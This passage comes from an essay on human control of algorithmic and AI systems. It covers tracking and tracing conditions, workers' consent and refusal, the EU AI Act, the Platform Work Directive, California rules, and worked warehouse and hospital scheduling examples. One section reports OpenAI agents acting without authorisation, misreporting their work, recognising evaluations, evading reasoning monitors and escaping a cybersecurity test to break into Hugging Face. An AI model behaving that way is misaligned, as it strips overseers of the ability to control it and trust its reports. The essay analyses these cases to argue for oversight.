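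Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. Whether a system does this depends partly on what it would do if the circumstances were different. For example, one program sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

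Warehouse software can fail in the same way. It might keep pickers out of an aisle with a damaged rack only because the aisle is congested. Once the congestion cleared, it would send them back in, because it was choosing routes for speed without accounting for danger.

The reasons can belong to the system's designers, to managers or to legislators as well as to the person using it, so a picker's dislike of the plan doesn't show that the software is outside human control. A system can also meet the tracking condition while pursuing a bad goal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who disagree about which reasons matter will disagree about whether a system tracks them.

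Tracing means that the outcome leads back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understood both what it could do and that others could hold them responsible. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Likewise, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result.

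Their aviation example applies this to machines. Airliners have collision-avoidance systems that pilots normally defer to in a split-second emergency, though they can override them. A pilot should check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the equipment will let the pilot do what they ought to do. If the pilot skips the check and then can't avoid a collision, responsibility traces back to that omission. If the designers made a proper check impossible, responsibility traces back to them.

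The two conditions leave a good deal for machines to decide, since they allow a highly autonomous machine as long as somebody understood it well enough and took responsibility for using it. A restaurant owner answers for food poisoning without having cooked the meal, and a company could similarly answer for every route its software chooses. Criminal punishment is harder to assign this way, because a company can't make someone guilty simply by writing their name on a form. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention and an opportunity to act otherwise.

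### The people who bear the risk

The picker under the damaged rack has a different kind of claim. The picker is the one who would be injured, and may know things about the aisle or their own health that nobody has entered into the software. The claim is even stronger in medicine. A patient may prefer to live with a painful hip for another month to attend a daughter's wedding, and a program with no information about that preference cannot discover it by planning better. People affected by a decision therefore have reason to demand a chance to consent to the risk, or at least to contest the decision.

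Consent means little if workers lose their jobs for refusing, and an appeal after an injury comes too late to prevent it. One worker's objection can also make things worse for another. If a picker declines the aisle with the heaviest goods, a colleague has to take it. A worker's claim to decide is therefore strongest over their own body and over mistakes in their own record. It is weaker over the whole plan, where the staff may deserve a collective say but no single picker should have a veto.

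A person can contest a decision even if a machine made it. A machine could even review the appeal, but a program that used the same data and method would mostly repeat the original mistakes. A useful appeal goes to somebody who can consider other evidence and change the rule as well as the result.

### When nobody can verify what a machine is aiming at

An AI agent can plan well and still do things its owner never authorised. This is the most recent reason for human control, and events at OpenAI in 2026 made it much more concrete.

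OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time when run without the public product's safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

The model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it on 28 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, relied on outside tools when this was unsafe and failed to report accurately what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1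 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

The inaccurate reports are the most worrying of these faults for anyone supervising an agent, because a manager who relies on the reports can't detect the other two. The faults may also be hard to separate from things customers want. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and that Jain found it difficult to balance persistence against staying in scope.

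A model with a perfect test score may still exceed its authority at work. If it never breaks its limits in 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be 1 per cent, since a model with that rate would get through all 300 about one time in 20 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a model making 10,000 decisions a shift in a warehouse could exceed its authority about 100 times a shift. This calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the work. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score of zero on OpenAI's own test, but Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, using different tests, found it more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers.

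Such evidence is weaker still when a model can recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, and more often left out obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's safety document, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, adds that in some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. On most tests of whether it behaved as intended, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had shelved an earlier model partly for misreporting, and the one it released also had a reporting problem, though presumably a milder one.

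Nobody can verify a human manager's aims either, as defenders of machine authority can point out, so employers rely on references, a track record and the threat of dismissal. But a dishonest manager usually damages one branch, while thousands of companies may run copies of the same model, which can make the same bad choice in all of them at once. It is also unclear whether any punishment would deter a program.

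Human approval is a weak safeguard when the approver sees only the agent's own report, so limits on what the agent can access are more dependable. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access. Unverified aims are a good reason to set such limits and keep a way to shut the machine down, but a poor reason to have someone approve every plan. They are a much weaker reason to distrust an ordinary routing program, because an engineer can read its goal in the code. If researchers learn to verify the aims of AI agents, this reason for human control will disappear, but the injured picker's claims will still be a reason for it.

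### People who can refuse

As long as machines need people to do physical work, people can refuse to carry out the machines' plans. For example, a crew could refuse a program's order to dump poison in a river. On this view, robots' limited physical skill is a safeguard, and more skilled robots would weaken it.

The Kapp Putsch offers some historical support. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin, but workers went on strike and many civil servants refused to carry out the new government's orders. The putschists couldn't run the country themselves, and the coup collapsed within days.

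A simple calculation shows when refusal is likely to work. Suppose a harmful plan has *k* tasks, each needing one person, and each person independently refuses with probability *r*. If nobody can replace a person who refuses, the chance that somebody blocks the plan is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*.

With 50 tasks and a 5 per cent chance of refusal, this is 92 per cent. Now suppose the software can offer each task to two more people. All three have to refuse to block it, so the chance becomes

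1 − (1 − *r*^3)^*k*,

or about 0.6 per cent. Finding a replacement is exactly what software that assigns work does well. If one courier declines an order, the app offers it to the next, and RentAHuman had far more registered workers than jobs.

Pay makes workers less likely to refuse unsafe orders. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that platform workers in several countries said bonuses, ratings and other pressures from the apps pushed them to accept such orders. It also cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. A courier earning that little can hardly afford to turn down an order because the road is icy. Soldiers have more to fear, since they can be imprisoned for refusing an order.

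Dividing the work also removes people's reason to refuse. One person might buy a chemical, another rent a van and a third leave a parcel at an address, each doing an innocent errand without knowing about the others. Employers have always divided work, but a person who plans a crime this way has to deal with suspicious accomplices, while software could give the errands to strangers.

Refusal is most effective when people know what the plan is, are hard to replace and act together. An anaesthetist can stop an operation by refusing to start, because the hospital can't find a substitute in two minutes. Pickers can do the same through a union, since they are far more likely to all refuse a task if they have agreed to do so. Refusal can also block good plans, for instance if a crew refuses to unload vaccines.

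Better robots would make people less likely to block a harmful plan. If robots took over 40 of the 50 tasks in the example, leaving ten people who could refuse, the chance that at least one of them blocked the plan would be 40 per cent, down from 92 per cent with 50 people, even if no one who refused could be replaced. But some harmful plans already need no physical work by people. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without relying on pickers or couriers who could have refused.

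Machines' dependence on people for physical work is therefore a real check in a few places, but an unreliable one for the badly paid, easily replaced workers whom software most often directs. A legal right to refuse would protect those workers better, so it would be unwise to slow down useful robots to preserve that dependence.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most detailed general rule on human oversight. It requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

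The list of high-risk uses includes AI that employers use to decide on promotion or dismissal, to monitor and evaluate performance, or to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. Software that only sends the nearest picker to a shelf may fall outside the list, but it is probably covered if it also scores how fast the picker works. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

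The EU's Platform Work Directive is narrower but gives workers more. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise paid work through an app or website. Platforms must explain their automated systems, and they can't leave dismissals to an algorithm. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, workers can have a human review significant decisions and can contest them. The directive also presumes that workers are employees if the platform directs and controls their work.

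Member states had to write all this into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Human Rights Watch reported in late November that eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft.

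The delay matters because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until national law puts it into effect. A courier in Berlin can't yet use the directive against a platform in court, although European data-protection law already limits some decisions made by software alone. A bad implementation may be worse than a delay. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, who fears that the Czech government could use the directive as a Trojan horse to reduce protections elsewhere in its labour law.

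Most warehouse pickers will probably gain nothing from the EU's Platform Work Directive. According to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, a platform must, among other things, provide a service at a distance at a recipient's request and organise individuals' work as an essential part of that service. Customers of an online shop request goods rather than a picker's work, so the shop probably falls outside this definition. A warehouse that found its staff through an app would come closer to meeting it.

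California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, forbids employers to rely solely on software when they discipline or dismiss somebody. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that an employer who relies "primarily" on software must have a person corroborate the result, using the underlying data or other evidence such as witness interviews. The act doesn't define "primarily", so an employer might try to avoid this duty by claiming that the software's score was only one of several factors.

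National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads an employee's timecards and reports chronic absence. If a reviewer finds in the personnel file that the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't use the software's finding. The article gives the act's start date as 1 January 2027, but the other legal summaries give 1 July 2027.

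The act does not regulate how employers assign work. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring, job assignments and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. An older state law helps pickers more during a shift. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it requires employers to describe each quota in writing when they hire someone. Employers also can't punish workers for missing a quota that would prevent them from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety law.

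### Five powers on a warehouse shift

Authority over a job includes at least five powers: setting its goals, approving a plan, changing the plan, stopping the work and answering for the result. One person rarely needs to hold all five. The table shows a reasonable way to divide them in a warehouse and in a hospital that plans its operations with software.

| Power | Warehouse shift | Hospital operating list | Main grounds |
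|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Managers, after consulting staff | Hospital and clinicians set priorities; each patient decides what treatment is for | Claims of those affected; answerability |
| Approving plans | Software, within limits set by managers | Senior clinician approves the list; each patient consents to their own operation | Competence in the warehouse; answerability and consent in the hospital |
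| Changing plans | Software reorders stops; managers change the work rate | Software proposes; a clinician decides who waits | Competence for the timetable; answerability for the priorities |
| Stopping action | Any picker for an unsafe task; supervisors for the whole floor | Anyone in the operating theatre who sees a danger; the patient beforehand | Claims of those at risk; unverified aims |
| Answering for results | Site manager and company | Surgeon for the operation; hospital for the list and its software | Answerability |

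Suppose 40 pickers have to collect 16,000 items in an eight-hour shift, or 50 an hour each. After two hours they have collected 4,000. A lorry then arrives late, and ten pickers have to unload it for the rest of the shift. The software divides the remaining 12,000 items among the other 30 pickers, who now have to collect 67 an hour each.

On the screen this is a change of plan, and the software's competence is a reason to let it make such changes. For the pickers it is a change of goal, because the software has put finishing the orders ahead of keeping to a safe pace. Perhaps nobody meant to let it make that choice. Managers can remove the conflict by setting a maximum rate beforehand. With a limit of 50 items an hour each, the 30 pickers would collect 9,000 more items, and a manager would have to decide whether to call in extra staff or let 3,000 items go out late.

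A picker who sees a leaning stack should be able to stop work without permission, since the stack may fall on them. Some stops will be mistaken and delay a van, so managers should record and investigate them. But they shouldn't penalise the picker, for the same reason that a hospital shouldn't penalise a doctor for unnecessary stops.

If the warehouse replaces its scheduling program with an AI agent that can also order stock and hire temporary staff, it matters more that the agent's aims are unverified. Managers would then need to cap its spending and control which systems it can access, however good its schedules were.

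### The same powers on an operating list

A hospital's operating theatre is available for 480 minutes. Its software has scheduled four operations of 100, 130, 90 and 120 minutes, including cleaning, which total 440 minutes. The first operation overruns by 70 minutes, so the last would now finish half an hour late.

If the hospital has set the software to avoid overtime and use as many minutes as possible, it will postpone the third patient. That uses 420 minutes, compared with 390 if the fourth patient waits and 380 if the second does. But the third patient has a suspected cancer, and the fourth has a hernia that can safely wait a month. A surgeon would postpone the fourth and accept some idle theatre time, or ask the staff to stay for another half hour.

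Somebody could enter the cancer into the software, which would then postpone a different patient. But the software would still need a value for how many minutes of theatre time a week's delay for a cancer patient is worth, and that can't be worked out from records of past operations. Clinicians and the hospital have to choose a priority that patients would have reason to accept, and answer for it. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a new state law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. Deciding that a cancer can't wait plainly requires such judgement, but finding a gap for a short operation may not.

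Patients' own powers are strong but limited. The third patient can refuse the operation for any reason at any time before the anaesthetic, even if the software and every doctor think this is a mistake, because consent overrides competence here. They can also challenge the postponement if it rests on a wrong diagnosis in the record. But they can't insist on going ahead of someone whose need is greater, because that patient has the same kind of claim.

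In scheduling, too, the most competent judge may not be the one who is answerable for the outcome. Suppose the software predicts 130 minutes for the second operation, but the surgeon, who will have to answer for it, insists on booking 90. If the software's predictions have been more accurate than the surgeon's, the hospital should book 130, because the patient at the end of the list bears the consequences of an overrun and had no say in the booking. Once the operation has begun, the surgeon should take as long as it needs.
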